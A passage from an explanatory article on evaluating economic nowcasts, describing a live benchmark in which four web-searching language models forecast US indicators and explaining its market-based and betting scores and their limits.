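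The test excludes later data from the model's training, but the model's design still reflects later experience, which matters by Diebold's standard. Although the test starts in 1999, the model's architecture dates from 2026, and its artificial series include sudden breaks and short-lived spikes. Anyone who had seen 2008 and 2020 would want a model to handle these, whereas a forecaster in 1999 might not have thought of them.

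### Testing language models live

Zhao and colleagues avoided both problems by collecting nowcasts before the figures came out. Their LiveMacroEval, published in August 2026, covers 16 US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and housing starts. They tested four language models with web search: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B. Each model produced a new nowcast every hour, from the last week of the reference month until the official release. The test ran for six months and covered reference periods from November 2025 to March 2026.

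GPT-5, the best of the four models, roughly tied with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It scored +0.004, where zero means equal to this consensus. The other three scored somewhat lower. The models tended to do better than the consensus on production and housing and worse on prices and retail sales.

The score is unusual, because it measures how well the nowcasts predict share prices. For each release, Zhao and colleagues subtract the consensus from the model's last nowcast. They multiply the difference by an estimate of how strongly share prices usually react to surprises in that indicator, which gives a predicted return for the minutes around the release. The consensus always implies a return of zero. If C is the sum of squared errors for the consensus and M is the sum for the model, the score is

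(C - M)/(C + M)

Suppose inflation exceeds the consensus by an amount that normally lowers share prices by 0.2 percent, and a model predicted the inflation figure exactly. If prices fall by 0.5 percent, C is 0.25 and M is 0.09, so the score is 0.47. If prices instead rise by 0.1 percent for some other reason, C is 0.01 and M is still 0.09, so the score is -0.8 even though the nowcast was just as accurate.

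Averaging over many releases reduces this noise, but the test has at most about 80 releases, or roughly five per monthly indicator. The score usefully gives more weight to figures that matter to markets. Zhao and colleagues also report the squared errors for each indicator in an appendix, and these are more useful for judging how far off a nowcast is likely to be.

A tie with the consensus is also hard to interpret because a model that copied the consensus would score zero. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying and found no evidence of it. Even so, the models could read economists' commentary and other institutions' nowcasts online, so their accuracy partly depends on human forecasters' work.

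A second score measures the profit from betting one dollar every hour on the range of values that contains the latest nowcast. On GDP, three of the four models earned more than bets based on GDPNow would have, but bets based on the New York Fed's nowcast would have earned more than any of them. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the Bloomberg consensus beat every language model. The number of bets greatly overstates the evidence behind these results. For example, a single official figure decided all 1,423 bets that GPT-5 placed in one GDP window. The score also depends on when the market was wrong, so a model can earn much more by being right before the market than by being right along with it.

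In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested different ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single model scored -0.080, while a team, with one copy researching the nowcast and another checking it, scored +0.020. The team stayed much closer to the consensus, predicting surprises about a quarter as large as the single model's. It also got the direction right more often (54 percent of releases against 38 percent). Part of the team's better score may come from predicting smaller surprises, since a model with little skill at predicting surprises does best by keeping its predictions small.

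All four models date from 2025 and newer ones now exist, so the results may understate what current models can do. Zhao and colleagues are still collecting nowcasts, but developers replace language models much faster than official figures accumulate. In the earlier export example, a forecaster needed about 130 months to confirm a 10 percent improvement. No current language model is likely to stay in use for nearly that long, so a long live record will have to combine several models, as GDPNow's already does.
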